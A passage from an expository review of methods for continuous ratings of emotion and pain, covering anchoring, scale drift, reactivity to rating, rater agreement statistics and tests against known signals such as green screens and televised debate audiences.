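Researchers can also show the anchor openly. *For better or for worse?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 178 people rated their emotions in daily life with three kinds of slider:

- an absolute slider from 0 to 100
- the same slider with a mark labelled "Last" at the person's previous answer
- a relative slider from −50 ("much less") to +50 ("much more"), on which people compared their feeling with the previous one.

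The experiment lasted 12 days, with ten surveys a day and a new slider every four days, according to *Visualizing previous ratings improves measurement in ESM / EMA studies*, a summary by the makers of the m-Path app.

People found the slider with the mark the easiest and most accurate. Its ratings contained less measurement error, and estimates of how much each person's emotions varied were often more stable and, in a few cases, more closely related to traits such as neuroticism. m-Path presents that last result as a general advantage, omitting that it held in only a few cases. The relative slider did badly, and *For better or for worse?* advises against it. m-Path mentions confusion, drift and poor reliability as problems with it.

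The marked slider could show less measurement error without being more accurate. If someone rates their happiness ten points too high at noon, a mark at that position may lead them to repeat the error at two o'clock. The two answers then agree, and a statistical model is likely to treat the shared error as a lasting feeling. The improved links with neuroticism are harder to explain this way, but they appeared in only a few cases.

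A dial that stays where the rater leaves it works like the marked slider, because the rater can always see or feel the last answer. But the daily surveys were usually more than an hour apart, and people forget their last answer in that time. It is less clear that a reminder would help someone who rated the same scene a second ago.

### When the meaning of the numbers drifts

Over days or weeks, a rating can change because the person feels differently or because they use the scale differently. m-Path gives the example of someone who rates their happiness at 0 after an argument with a friend, and then learns that the friend has died. The scale goes no lower, so the person can only repeat the 0 or start rating arguments above 0 from now on. Marking the previous answer on the scale does not solve this problem, as m-Path acknowledges.

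To detect drift, researchers need people to rate something that stays the same, such as the imagined events in the study by Cloos and colleagues. But people rated those events only twice, so the changes in individual answers could be drift or ordinary inconsistency. A third rating would help tell them apart, because drift should move answers further from the first one over time, while random inconsistency should stay about the same size. In a laboratory session, researchers could repeat one short clip at the beginning, middle and end.

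### Changes or levels

Because people compare each item with earlier ones, some researchers prefer to ask for comparisons or to use only the order of the ratings. Yannakakis and Martinez argue that people report changes in emotion more reliably than levels. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues explain this view by saying that people judge an emotion against an anchor, whether or not the researcher provides one. Raters all have the same anchor when they choose the happier of two clips, but each supplies their own when giving a number.

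The argument also has a mathematical side. Suppose that a rater converts an evaluation e(t) into a rating by

d(t) = h(e(t)) + c,

where h is any function that always rises and c is a constant. Raters may differ in both. One may use only the middle of the scale, and another may put neutral at 60. But d(t) is higher at one moment than at another exactly when e(t) is, so the order of the ratings is correct for both raters. Slow drift does little harm either. If c rises by ten points in an hour, it adds only 0.03 points to the difference between two readings ten seconds apart.

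Using only the order of the ratings does not help while the slider is leaving its starting position. If a rater's evaluation rises from 20 to 30 during the first few seconds while the slider moves from its starting position of 50 down to 30, the trace records a fall instead of a rise. If the rater doesn't move the slider for small changes, many of those changes are also recorded as ties.

The main objection to reporting changes is that they don't show the level. A pain that rises from 1 to 3 and one that rises from 7 to 9 produce the same change. A researcher can add the reported changes to a known starting level, but the errors add up too. If each report has an independent error with a standard deviation of s, the total error after n reports has a standard deviation of s · √n. If s is 5 points on a 100-point scale, this is about 32 points after 40 reports, as with ten surveys a day for four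 days. This may be one reason the relative slider drifted.

The level matters even more when the ratings serve as rewards. If an agent receives the change in the rating at each step, the changes over a whole episode add up to

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_{T−1}) = d_T − d₀.

The ratings between the first and last cancel out. An agent would receive no net penalty for a procedure that raises a patient's pain from 0 to 8, keeps it there for 20 minutes and lets it return to 0.

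Researchers can calculate changes from the levels recorded by an absolute slider. If they do not trust the levels themselves, they can convert the trace into pairs of better and worse moments. The relative slider's poor results are therefore a reason to avoid asking people to rate changes, but not a reason to avoid using the order of absolute ratings.

### Telling an anchor from a lasting feeling

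Successive ratings resemble each other partly because feelings last. A trace cannot show by itself how much of the resemblance comes from anchoring. Suppose that each rating is a mixture of the previous rating and the current feeling,

d_t = a · d_{t−1} + (1 − a) · e_t,

where a is the strength of the anchor, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that feelings persist from one moment to the next with strength ρ, apart from random changes:

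e_t = ρ · e_{t−1} + random change.

Combining the two equations gives

d_t = (a + ρ) · d_{t−1} − aρ · d_{t−2} + random change.

The coefficients on the earlier ratings depend only on the sum and the product of a and ρ, so swapping the two values doesn't change the coefficients. A fleeting feeling with a strong anchor (ρ = 0.2, a = 0.9) therefore produces the same pattern of correlations as a lasting feeling with a weak anchor (ρ = 0.9, a = 0.2).

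Comparing instruments gives only weak evidence of anchoring. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* describes a two-week study in which 56 people answered with sliders and 63 with seven-point scales. Successive answers were somewhat more alike with sliders. Sliders may anchor people more, but the difference could also come from rounding to seven points, which adds random error and so weakens correlations. If feelings vary with a standard deviation of one point, rounding alone lowers a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.46.

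Randomized starting positions would be a more direct test. Raters would be randomly assigned to watch a film with the slider starting at either 20 or 80. The two groups should feel the same on average, so any difference between their average traces must come from the starting position. If the initial 60-point gap closes within several seconds, raters only needed time to adjust the slider. If an 8-point gap remains a minute later, they are anchored, and removing the opening seconds won't correct the bias.

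The experiments on settling and cues did not vary the starting position in this way. Ariely always started the cursor at 50, and Gim and colleagues always started it at the centre of the semicircle. In the video study, the slider's starting position varied, but it was low after a bad clip and high after a good one. The previous clip could therefore have affected the next rating through the viewer's judgement as well as the slider's position. Moving the slider to a random position during the grey pause would have separated the two effects.

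Another way is to remove the slider. In *Emotions in the Brain Are Dynamic and Contextually Dependent*, people heard the same pieces of music in different orders and pressed a button when they felt a particular emotion. If the order changes when they press, a slider's position cannot be the cause. Ishikawa and colleagues' experiment on offset analgesia provides similar evidence, because it gave participants a new scale for each rating.

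A forced reset tests for anchoring in the middle of a trace. The computer moves the cursor to a random position, and the rater moves it back to match their feeling. If the feeling is steady and the rater isn't anchored, the cursor will return to about the same level from either side. An anchored rater will stop short, too high after a reset to 90 and too low after a reset to 10. The test works with an on-screen cursor controlled by keys or a joystick, but not with an ordinary dial whose angle is the rating, because the computer cannot turn the dial. Each reset also interrupts the rater, who needs several seconds to settle, so resetting the cursor every ten seconds would lose much of the trace.

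## Reactivity to the act of rating

Rating adds a second task to watching a film or enduring pain, and reactivity is any change that this task causes. Rating could change the feeling itself, making a sad film feel more or less sad to viewers who keep asking themselves how sad they are. It could leave the feeling unchanged but affect how people remember or judge it later. It could also change the behaviour being rated, as it surely would if spouses had to turn a dial while they argued.

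People who don't rate leave no trace, so researchers can't detect the effects of rating by studying traces alone. They have to compare something that raters and non-raters can both provide. This is usually an overall judgement made afterwards, which makes it hard to tell whether rating changed what people felt or what they remembered.

### Remembered pain with and without live rating

Ariely tested this in the finger-vice experiment. Each of the 40 participants went through the same 21 trials (seven patterns of pressure at three durations) in two blocks, tracking their pain with the cursor in only one of them. Half did the tracking block first. After every trial in both blocks, participants typed a single number for their overall pain. People used the scale very differently, so Ariely converted each person's answers to a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The comparison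 uses only these overall answers, so the first four seconds that Ariely cut from the traces don't affect it.

| Pattern of pressure | Remembered pain with live rating | Without live rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, low | 36.0 | 35.0 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Constant, medium | 43.9 | 40.7 | +3.2 |
| Constant, high | 59.0 | 57.0 | +2.0 |
| Rising | 55.2 | 58.9 | −3.7 |
| Falling | 51.4 | 48.3 | +3.1 |
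| Rising, then falling | 52.0 | 51.7 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Falling, then rising | 54.6 | 56.3 | −1.8 |

Live rating made no significant difference to remembered pain on average across the patterns, but it reduced the effect of the order of events. The rising and falling trials delivered the same total pressure in opposite orders. Without live rating, people remembered the rising trials as 10.6 points more painful than the falling ones, because they gave a lot of weight to the ending. With live rating, the gap shrank to 3.8 points.

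Ariely concludes that people reused their own ratings when they judged the whole trial, which pulled their answers towards the average of the trace. Someone who judged only by the average would give rising and falling pressure the same score. Other results fit this explanation. Longer trials raised remembered pain less in the block with live rating, as expected if people relied on an average, which does not grow with time. The variance of each person's answers was also about a fifth smaller in that block.

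A statistical model of the answers supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. A higher average live rating predicted higher remembered pain in the block with live rating and lower remembered pain in the block without it. However, the block without live rating had no traces of its own, so Ariely had to use those from the other block. This would be expected to worsen the fit, and because the average is strongly correlated with the peak and the final rating, its coefficient could easily change sign.

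Reusing an average doesn't explain every row of the table. When pressure is constant, the average equals the level, yet live rating raised remembered pain by 2 or 3 points at the medium and high levels. People may stop noticing a steady pain unless rating it keeps their attention on it. Attention might also explain the smaller gap between rising and falling pressure. Someone who attends to every second may remember the beginning better and so give the ending less weight, even without reusing an average.

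Distraction is a poorer explanation, because it should have lowered remembered pain for both rising and falling pressure. Response lag is more plausible. Because the cursor was still catching up, its final position would have been too low after rising pressure and too high after falling pressure, which could have skewed remembered pain if people looked back at it. But pressure changes four times as fast in a 10-second trial as in a 40-second one, so this error should be much larger in short trials. Ariely found no significant evidence that the effect of live rating on the patterns depended on duration.

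Ariely leaves open whether live rating changed people's memory of the pain or only the number they typed. Asking them which trial they would rather repeat, as in the cold-water experiment, would help separate the two. Some participants also said they kept tracking their pain mentally in the block without the cursor. If many did, the true effect of live rating is larger than the one in the table, although the order of the blocks made no measurable difference.

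The film viewers, the men with their hands in cold water and the colonoscopy patients in the studies of duration neglect all rated as they went along, which may have made them less sensitive to duration than people who simply live through an event. Live rating probably did not create the whole effect. In Ariely's experiment, increasing the duration from 10 to 40 seconds added an average of 2.7 points across the two blocks. Even if it added nothing in the block with live rating, it would have added only about 5.4 points in the other, half the difference between rising and falling pressure.

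In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, Redelmeier and colleagues collected ratings during the procedure partly to distract patients from noticing that doctors had added a few milder minutes for half of them. Both groups gave ratings, so rating alone cannot explain why the group with the extra minutes remembered less discomfort (4.4 against 4.9 on a 10-point scale). But rating may have changed the size of the benefit. In Ariely's experiment, live rating made falling pressure seem worse, so a gentle ending might help patients more if they give no ratings.

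The patients' later judgements correlated at 0.56 with the average of their ratings, 0.44 with the peak and 0.33 with the last three minutes. Patients could have produced this pattern by reusing their ratings or by remembering the whole procedure fairly well. A group that gave no ratings would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### Does rating change the feeling?

*The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating* (Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, 2003) argues that monitoring a feeling can damage it. The paper distinguishes between having a feeling and noticing it. People feel something at every waking moment but check what they feel only now and then, so someone absorbed in a difficult task may be enjoying it without noticing. Asking them for a rating makes them check, which may break their absorption.

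People may also partly guess their answer from their circumstances. Schooler and colleagues cite a study that asked students how many dates they had been on in the past month and how happy they were. The two answers correlated at 0.66 when the question about dates came first, and hardly at all when it came second.

In their own laboratory experiment, people who had to monitor their happiness throughout Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* reported being less happy than people who simply listened. This is direct evidence of reactivity, although the outcome is still a self-report. People who have spent several minutes examining their happiness may judge it more strictly, even if they enjoyed the music just as much.

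*Attention and emotion* (Hutcherson, Goldin and colleagues, 2005) found no such loss with films. In a brain scanner, 28 women watched nine two-minute clips: two comedy routines, two very sad scenes between an adult and a child, and five neutral clips, such as cooking demonstrations. Half turned a dial to show how amused or sad they felt, and the other half only watched. All of them then saw the clips again and used the dial to show how they had felt the first time.

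The two groups' ratings on this second viewing did not differ significantly. Women who had rated from the start gave the comedy clips an average of 2.5, and those who had only watched gave them 3.4. With 14 women in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. By a rough calculation from the published test, rating from the start could have lowered amusement by as much as 2.3 points or raised it by as much as half a point. The data rule out a very large effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter to most researchers.

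The brain scans add some evidence that doesn't depend on what the women reported. Rating increased activity in several regions linked to attention and to sensing the state of the body, but it did not significantly weaken the response in any region that responded to the films. By contrast, an earlier study with still pictures by Taylor and colleagues found that rating reduced reported sadness and activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional responses.

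Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that viewers following a story need less thought to say how they feel than viewers looking at an isolated picture. If so, monitoring their feelings may be especially likely to change how listeners experience ambiguous music, which gives them no plot to follow and no obvious emotion to report.

An average can also hide differences between people. In another study, Hutcherson, Goldin and colleagues found that extraverts' striatum, a region involved in reward, responded less to sad films, but only when they were attending to their emotions. Attention did not affect the link between extraversion and responses to amusing films.

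Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison in pain research. They recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps during the slow cycles of painful heat, with continuous rating in some trials and without it in others. A brain rhythm with the same ten-second cycle appeared in both, and rating made no clear difference to its strength, so the brain's response to the heat did not depend on the rating task. People with a stronger rhythm in the trials without rating also gave higher pain ratings in the other trials.

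Rating did increase activity at two and three times the frequency of the stimulus, clearly for tones but only slightly for pain. One source of the slow rhythm was also estimated to be on the side of the brain opposite the heated hand when people only felt the heat, but opposite the rating hand when they rated it. A researcher looking for brain activity related to a feeling can therefore find activity related to moving the slider instead. The unchanged brain rhythm does not prove that the heat hurt equally in both conditions, because nobody reported their pain in the trials without rating.

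### Rating in virtual reality

Some of the disturbance might come from the display that shows people their rating, rather than from rating itself. In *AffectTracker*, Fourcade, Malandrone and colleagues tested this with 51 people in virtual-reality headsets. Participants watched the same four one-minute videos in each of four blocks. In three blocks, they reported valence and arousal during the videos by moving a thumb on a touchpad. In one of these, they saw a dot on a grid. In another, they saw a pulsing shape that became spikier for unpleasant feelings and pulsed faster for high arousal. In the third, they saw no display, but the controller vibrated every two seconds to remind them to rate. In the remaining block, they did not rate during the videos. They gave an overall rating after each video in all four blocks.

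People found rating mildly distracting. On a scale from 0 to 6, distraction averaged about 1.5 with each type of live rating and 0.5 without it. Removing the display did not reduce the distraction, so it seems to come from rating itself. People also found the touchpad harder to use without the display. Their sense of being present in the virtual scene stayed about the same in all four blocks.

Fourcade and colleagues also report that overall ratings were equivalent with and without live rating, meaning that any difference was reliably smaller than 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1. From this they infer that rating did not alter the experience. But Ariely's results show why an average over different stimuli can be misleading, and the averages for individual videos suggest that something similar may have happened here:

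| Overall arousal | No live rating | Pulsing shape | Grid | No display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haunted house | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Wingsuit skydiving | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Abandoned power plant | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| Puppies | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.13 | −0.20 |

With the pulsing shape, people gave the two exciting videos higher arousal ratings than they did without live rating, and gave the two calm videos lower ones. These differences cancel almost exactly in the average over the four videos, but the gap between exciting and calm videos grew from 0.84 to 1.07. The gap did not widen with the grid. The table doesn't show whether the change is larger than chance would produce, so the change is a reason to test each video separately but not yet a finding.

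Reuse of the trace does not explain the result for the haunted house video. People's live arousal ratings with the pulsing shape averaged only 0.31 for that video, so reusing them should have lowered the overall rating from 0.52, but it rose to 0.64. The shape itself might be responsible. It pulsed between 30 and 150 times a minute, roughly the range of a human heart rate, and Fourcade and colleagues warn that it could act as false feedback about the viewer's own heart.

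In a second study, 62 seated people used the pulsing shape throughout a 23-minute sequence of videos. They found it no more distracting than people had during the one-minute videos. Since everyone rated, the study cannot show whether 23 minutes of rating changed the experience.

It does show how much the relation between a trace and an overall rating can vary. The average of the trace correlated with the overall rating at 0.93 for valence and 0.87 for arousal with the short videos, but at 0.19 and 0.56 with the long sequence. Fourcade and colleagues take the high correlations as evidence that the traces are valid, and the low ones as evidence that traces record changes that an overall rating misses.

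Both conclusions may be right. The high correlations come from pooling four very different videos, whereas the low ones come from comparing people who had all seen the same sequence. Almost any sensible rating would distinguish a video of puppies from one of a haunted house. Reactivity is another reason for caution, because if people reuse their trace when they give an overall rating, the two will agree even when the trace is wrong.

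### When the rated behaviour can change

Unless the behaviour was filmed beforehand, rating can change it if the rater is also taking part or if the people being rated can see the scores. For example, a speaker might see the audience's rating curve on a screen in the hall and adjust the speech in response.

A robot arm that follows a fixed program clears the table the same way whether or not someone is rating it with a dial. Once the arm learns from the ratings, they are supposed to change what it does, and its trainers may change their standards in response. The remaining reactivity is in the rater, who may base a final score for the whole run on the dial ratings they gave during it. A system that treats the dial trace and the final score as independent would then count the same opinion twice.

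### Rating afterwards, less often or in separate groups

Rating a replay doesn't disturb the original experience, but it adds as much time as the event itself took. People also rely partly on memory, as the couples did, and may react anew to the recording. In the study by Hutcherson and colleagues, among the women who rated both viewings, traces from the two viewings correlated at 0.86 on average. The researchers take this as a sign that replay ratings can be quite accurate.

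This evidence is weaker than it looks because these women had already used the dial once and may have remembered their ratings. The correlation also combines comic, sad and neutral clips. A rater who remembered only the average level for each clip, and otherwise moved the dial at random by about 0.8 points during both viewings, would still produce a correlation of about 0.86. Correlations within single clips, from people who had not rated before, would be a much better test.

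In Goldin (2005), participants watched films in a scanner, then watched them again and rated how they had felt the first time. For amusing films, an analysis fitted to each person found brain activity that a plain comparison between films had missed. This suggests that participants did not mostly invent the timing of their replay ratings, since invented timing should have been little use for explaining activity recorded during the first viewing.

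Replaying a two-hour film in full is rarely practical. In *Exploring Retrospective Annotation in Long-Videos for Emotion Recognition*, Bota, Cesar and colleagues (2024) let people watch a whole film undisturbed and then rate selected ten-second clips from it. They argue that live rating is distracting and becomes exhausting over long videos. The earlier studies they review only partly support this, since two found a similar mental workload for live and later rating, and a third found live rating easier.

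Bota and colleagues also describe how memory can distort later ratings. As the feeling fades, people rely more on their beliefs about the situation and themselves. Neurotic people tend to recall more negative emotion than they reported at the time, and extraverts tend to recall more positive emotion than they reported. Replaying the clip gives people some context but does not remove these tendencies.

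The choice of clips adds another error. One of their methods picks moments when the viewer's skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, starts to rise, and puts the strongest first. Suppose a film has an intensity of 8 for a tenth of its length and 4 for the rest, so its true average is 4.4. If half the selected clips come from the intense tenth, the average rating will be 6. Choosing clips at random avoids this bias but will often miss brief events.

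Replay has fewer drawbacks when the rating is about an agent's behaviour. The rater doesn't have to recall a past feeling, because everything they need to judge is on the recording, and they can pause it. But a rater who knows that a robot arm will drop a glass at the end may mark down a careful grip at the beginning. Rating during the first viewing avoids this hindsight, though the response lag returns.

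Sparse prompts disturb people less often than a dial does, but each prompt still makes people stop and examine what they feel. Sparse prompts also miss short events, as the one-minute pain ratings did. If prompts come at regular intervals, people may start to wait for them, but random timing prevents this.

Researchers can reduce the disturbance further by spreading the prompts over many people. If 600 viewers each give one rating at a randomly chosen point in a ten-minute film, every ten-second stretch gets about 10 ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points across viewers, the average for each stretch has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. Each viewer watches undisturbed until their one prompt, but the method produces only a rough curve for the group and no individual traces.

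A split sample, in which some people rate live and others only give an overall judgement, is the most direct way to detect reactivity. But it takes a large number of people to detect a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 · (s/Δ)²

people, where s is the standard deviation between people. With s = 20 and Δ = 3, that is about 700 in each group. Ariely needed only 40 people because each of them took part in both conditions, though this allowed habits from one block to carry over into the other.

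Splitting the sample also leaves the group that did not rate without traces. A researcher who wants to relate that group's overall judgements to the course of the event has to use the raters' average trace. If people's feelings differ a great deal, the relation will look weak even when rating has no effect. For example, if the average trace accounts for half of the variation in individual feelings, its correlation with them cannot exceed √0.5, or 0.71.

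Splitting the raters into two groups is easier to justify for recordings of an agent, because everyone judges the same behaviour and the differences between raters are mostly errors to average out. One group can rate the steps while the other scores complete runs, so that no one bases a final score on their own dial ratings.

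## Agreement between raters and tests against a known signal

Averaging several traces helps only if the raters are responding to the same thing. Researchers usually check this by measuring how closely the traces agree. But raters can agree and all be wrong, for example if everyone responds three seconds late. To find such errors, researchers ask people to rate something a machine can measure, such as the colour of a screen, and compare the traces with the true values.

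### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which shows how closely two traces follow a straight-line relationship. Unlike r, the concordance correlation also penalises differences in level and spread:

r_c = 2 r s₁ s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²],

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two traces and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose one rater's trace has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, while another rater makes the same movements at half the size around an average of 70. Then r is 1, but r_c is only 400/900, or 0.44. The plain correlation is enough for a researcher who wants to know when feelings rose and fell. The concordance correlation is a better guide when a fixed number, such as 50, has to mean the same thing for every rater.

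Cronbach's alpha gives one figure for a whole group. If the raters all use about the same range, it is

α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄],

where k is the number of raters and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Take an average correlation of 0.3, which means that one rater's trace accounts for only 9% of the variation in another's. With 5 raters, alpha is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. With 50 raters, it is 15/15.7, or 0.96, although any two of them agree as poorly as before. Researchers often call an alpha above 0.7 acceptable, and here a sixth rater would be enough to reach it.

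Alpha rises with the number of raters because it measures the reliability of their average trace. An alpha of 0.96 means that if another 50 similar people rated the same film, the two average traces should correlate at about 0.96. It is a poor guide to any single rater's trace, which would correlate with the average of a very large group at √0.3, or about 0.55.

Recent agreement figures for emotion ratings are not much higher than those in this example. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues, 2026), six trained students rated 1,496 video clips, averaging about eight seconds each, of young adults doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant. The students gave each clip both continuous and overall ratings. The table shows the average correlation between students, calculated either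 by clip or by exercise session.

| What the students rated | Continuous, by clip | Continuous, by session | Overall, by clip | Overall, by session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conduciveness (whether events suit the person's wishes) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Pleasantness | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Coping (whether the person can handle the situation) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Arousal | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
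| Novelty (how unexpected events are) | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Students agreed least about novelty, probably because it depends on what the person in the video expected, which an eight-second clip seldom reveals. By the formula, the average of all six students would still have an alpha of 0.79 for novelty, although two students shared only 14% of the variation. Students agreed less in their overall ratings than in their continuous ones when agreement was calculated by clip, but mostly agreed more when it was calculated by session. The difficulty of moving a control in time therefore can't be the only reason for the low agreement.

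Some raters agree about when a feeling rises and falls but not about its level. In *Fifty Shades of Green*, Booth and Narayanan (2020) proposed signed differential agreement for such cases, a measure that uses only the direction of change. Between each reading and the next, two traces score +1 if both rise, both fall or neither changes, and −1 otherwise. The measure is the average of these scores. In *People make mistakes*, Booth and Narayanan (2024) illustrate it with two invented traces that always move in the same direction but at different levels. Cronbach's alpha for the pair is −0.18, while signed differential agreement is 1, the maximum.

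This measure counts a one-point change as much as a forty-point drop, and it gives a higher score when both raters leave the slider still. Suppose two people each hold the slider still in 90% of steps and otherwise move it up or down at random. Their directions match in 81.5% of steps, which gives a score of 0.63, although their ratings are unrelated.

### Rating a green screen

Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018), in *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-time Annotations*, asked ten people to rate how green a video was, from 0 to 1, as the shade changed. They used two videos, A and B. The task was about as easy as continuous rating gets, because nobody had to interpret a face or examine a feeling.

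People still made consistent mistakes. They overshot when the shade changed and sometimes moved the control when it had not, perhaps to correct an earlier error. They also rated the same shade differently at different times. They were much better at showing whether the green was increasing or decreasing. Their agreement was excellent by the usual standard. *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing* (Booth and Narayanan, 2020) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.97 for the group, using a version equivalent to Cronbach's alpha.

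After correcting for delay, Booth and colleagues averaged the ten traces. The average correlated with the true greenness at 0.906 for video A and 0.969 for video B. They then tried to correct the remaining errors by asking people to compare shades:

1. A program finds the stretches where the average trace is nearly flat.
2. People look at three of these stretches at a time and judge which of two is more like the third.
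3. From many such judgements, a program places all the stretches on a single line, with similar ones close together.
4. The program moves each flat stretch of the trace to its new level and adjusts the slopes between them to fit.

For example, if the average trace shows the same shade at 0.4 early in the video and at 0.6 later, the comparisons should place both stretches at about the same level, say 0.5. The program then raises the early stretch by 0.1, lowers the later one by 0.1, and changes the adjustment gradually between them.

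The correction raised the correlation to 0.967 for video A and 0.988 for video B. For video A, however, the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, fell from 0.946 to 0.939. Most of the gain there must therefore have come from better spacing between levels rather than better ordering of moments. Some of the original spacing error may not have been the raters' mistake, because perceived greenness need not rise in equal steps with the number that sets the screen's colour.

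### From green screens to violent films

Booth and Narayanan later tested a revised version of the correction on film violence, which has no physical measure. They chose five Hollywood films, one for each level of violence used by Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates films for parents. They cut the films into ten-minute clips, and ten online workers rated each clip continuously with the arrow keys.

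In the revised version, raters in effect vote at each second on whether violence is rising, falling or steady. These votes produced 327 steady excerpts. Other workers then chose the less violent excerpt from each pair they saw, and their choices set each excerpt's level of violence. There were 53,301 possible pairs, and Booth and Narayanan stopped after 20,000, when further comparisons no longer changed the result much.

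With the correction, the highest level of violence in each film had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the film's official rating. With a plain average of the traces, the correlation was only 0.15, because the workers had rated the worst moments of every film close to the maximum, despite instructions to keep the top of the scale for extreme violence. Someone who has seen only ten minutes of a comedy has little to compare its worst moment with, and direct comparisons between films solve that problem.

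With only five films, a rank correlation of 0.9 or more would occur about 4% of the time if their order were random. The correction also did better when Booth and Narayanan used the minimum, average, median or total violence instead of the maximum, but all five tests use the same films. More importantly, a rating for a whole film can't show whether the curve is right from second to second. For some clips, agreement between the workers was low or negative, so there may have been no shared curve to recover.

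### Screening raters in two minutes

A known signal can also help researchers choose raters. For *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) made two one-minute tests. In one, people used a mouse wheel to follow the brightness of a green screen. In the other, they followed the pitch of a tone. Twenty raters then watched 30 one-minute videos of shooting games and rated how engaged the player seemed. Ten were staff or students at the University of Malta with experience of such tasks. The other ten were online workers whom the researchers had picked from a group of 25 for their good scores on the two tests.

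| | Experienced raters | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness: signed differential agreement with the true signal | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Brightness: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Brightness: Cronbach's alpha | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Pitch: signed differential agreement with the true signal | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| Pitch: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Pitch: Cronbach's alpha | 0.99 | 0.97 |

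Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It separates the two groups clearly, while Cronbach's alpha hardly does. The number of raters can't explain this contrast. With ten raters, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation of about 0.76 between them, which is hard to reconcile with a Krippendorff's alpha below zero. The two statistics probably measure different things, such as the levels of the traces in one case and their changes in the other.

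Barthet and colleagues called a rater reliable on the tests if their signed differential agreement with the true signals averaged above zero, which means that the direction of their ratings matched the signal's in more than half of the steps. They used the same threshold for the game videos, but compared each person with the median trace of the others in their group. Reliability on the tests correctly predicted reliability on the game videos for 16 of the 20 people, and Barthet and colleagues conclude that short tests can identify unreliable raters with 80% accuracy.

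However, a person's group would have predicted their reliability better than the tests did. All ten online workers were unreliable on the game videos, and nine of the ten experienced raters were reliable, so a guess based on group alone would have been right 19 times out of 20. Within the experienced group, the tests were right about only six people. Three failed the tests but rated the games reliably, and one passed but fell just short on the games. Such tests can catch someone with broken headphones or no interest in the task, but there is little evidence yet that they can rank competent raters.

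Barthet and colleagues make a better case for using both tests. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.89 among the experienced raters, who all used the same equipment, but did not correlate significantly among the online workers, perhaps because some had poor sound or were listening to music.

### Viewers of election debates

Audience researchers have no true signal against which to check ratings of a politician's appeal. In *Do touch that dial*, a guide to the dial method, Lawson, Fischer and colleagues (2020) note that very few studies have examined the method's reliability. Some of those studies concern televised election debates in Germany.

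To test whether ratings were reliable, Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021), in *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, compared two halves of the same audience rather than showing viewers a debate twice. On a second viewing, people would know what the candidates were about to say. The study covered three debates before state elections in 2017. Viewers at home used their own phones or computers to rate the candidates with buttons from "−−" to "++", and the researchers treated the absence of a press as neutral. The researchers split the viewers into two random halves, smoothed each half's average trace over five seconds and correlated the two. They repeated this 1,000 times for each debate.

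| Debate | Viewers | Average time between a viewer's presses | Median correlation between halves | Estimated reliability of the whole audience's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | about 265 | 16 s | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | about 265 | 10 s | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Lower Saxony | 173 | 38 s | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Waldvogel and colleagues had set 0.6 as the minimum and concluded that the method did not meet it consistently. Their figures are for averages over half the audience, so they understate the reliability of the average over the full audience. The last column gives an estimate of that reliability, calculated by setting k = 2 in the formula for alpha. The estimate for Lower Saxony is still poor. Viewers there pressed the buttons much less often and also had to rate the moderators, but the study can't show whether either of these caused the poor result.

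By the same formula, a correlation of 0.68 between halves of about 134 people each implies an average correlation of only roughly 0.016 between two individual viewers. Low correlations are expected because button traces are mostly zeros, but someone watching the smooth curve on television couldn't tell how little the viewers agreed.

Waldvogel and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha for the consistency of each viewer over time, treating each speaking turn as a separate question about the candidate. The values ranged from 0.90 to 0.96. They point out, however, that for a candidate with 42 turns, an average correlation of 0.087 between turns is enough for an alpha of 0.8. Consistency can also be high because a loyal supporter presses "++" whenever their candidate speaks, in which case the ratings give no information about the speech.

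After accounting for party loyalty, a viewer's average rating of a candidate during the debate strongly predicted their later verdict on the candidate's performance, with standardised coefficients of 0.79 to 0.89 (a coefficient of 1 would mean that a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating went with a one-standard-deviation rise in the verdict). The average also helped to predict viewers' general opinion of the candidate after the debate, even with their earlier opinion held constant. But these viewers gave their verdicts straight after an hour or so of rating, and may have based them on their own button presses, as the participants in Ariely's finger-vice experiment seem to have done. The test also uses only each viewer's average, so it doesn't show that the ratings were accurate at particular moments.

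#### Dials and buttons

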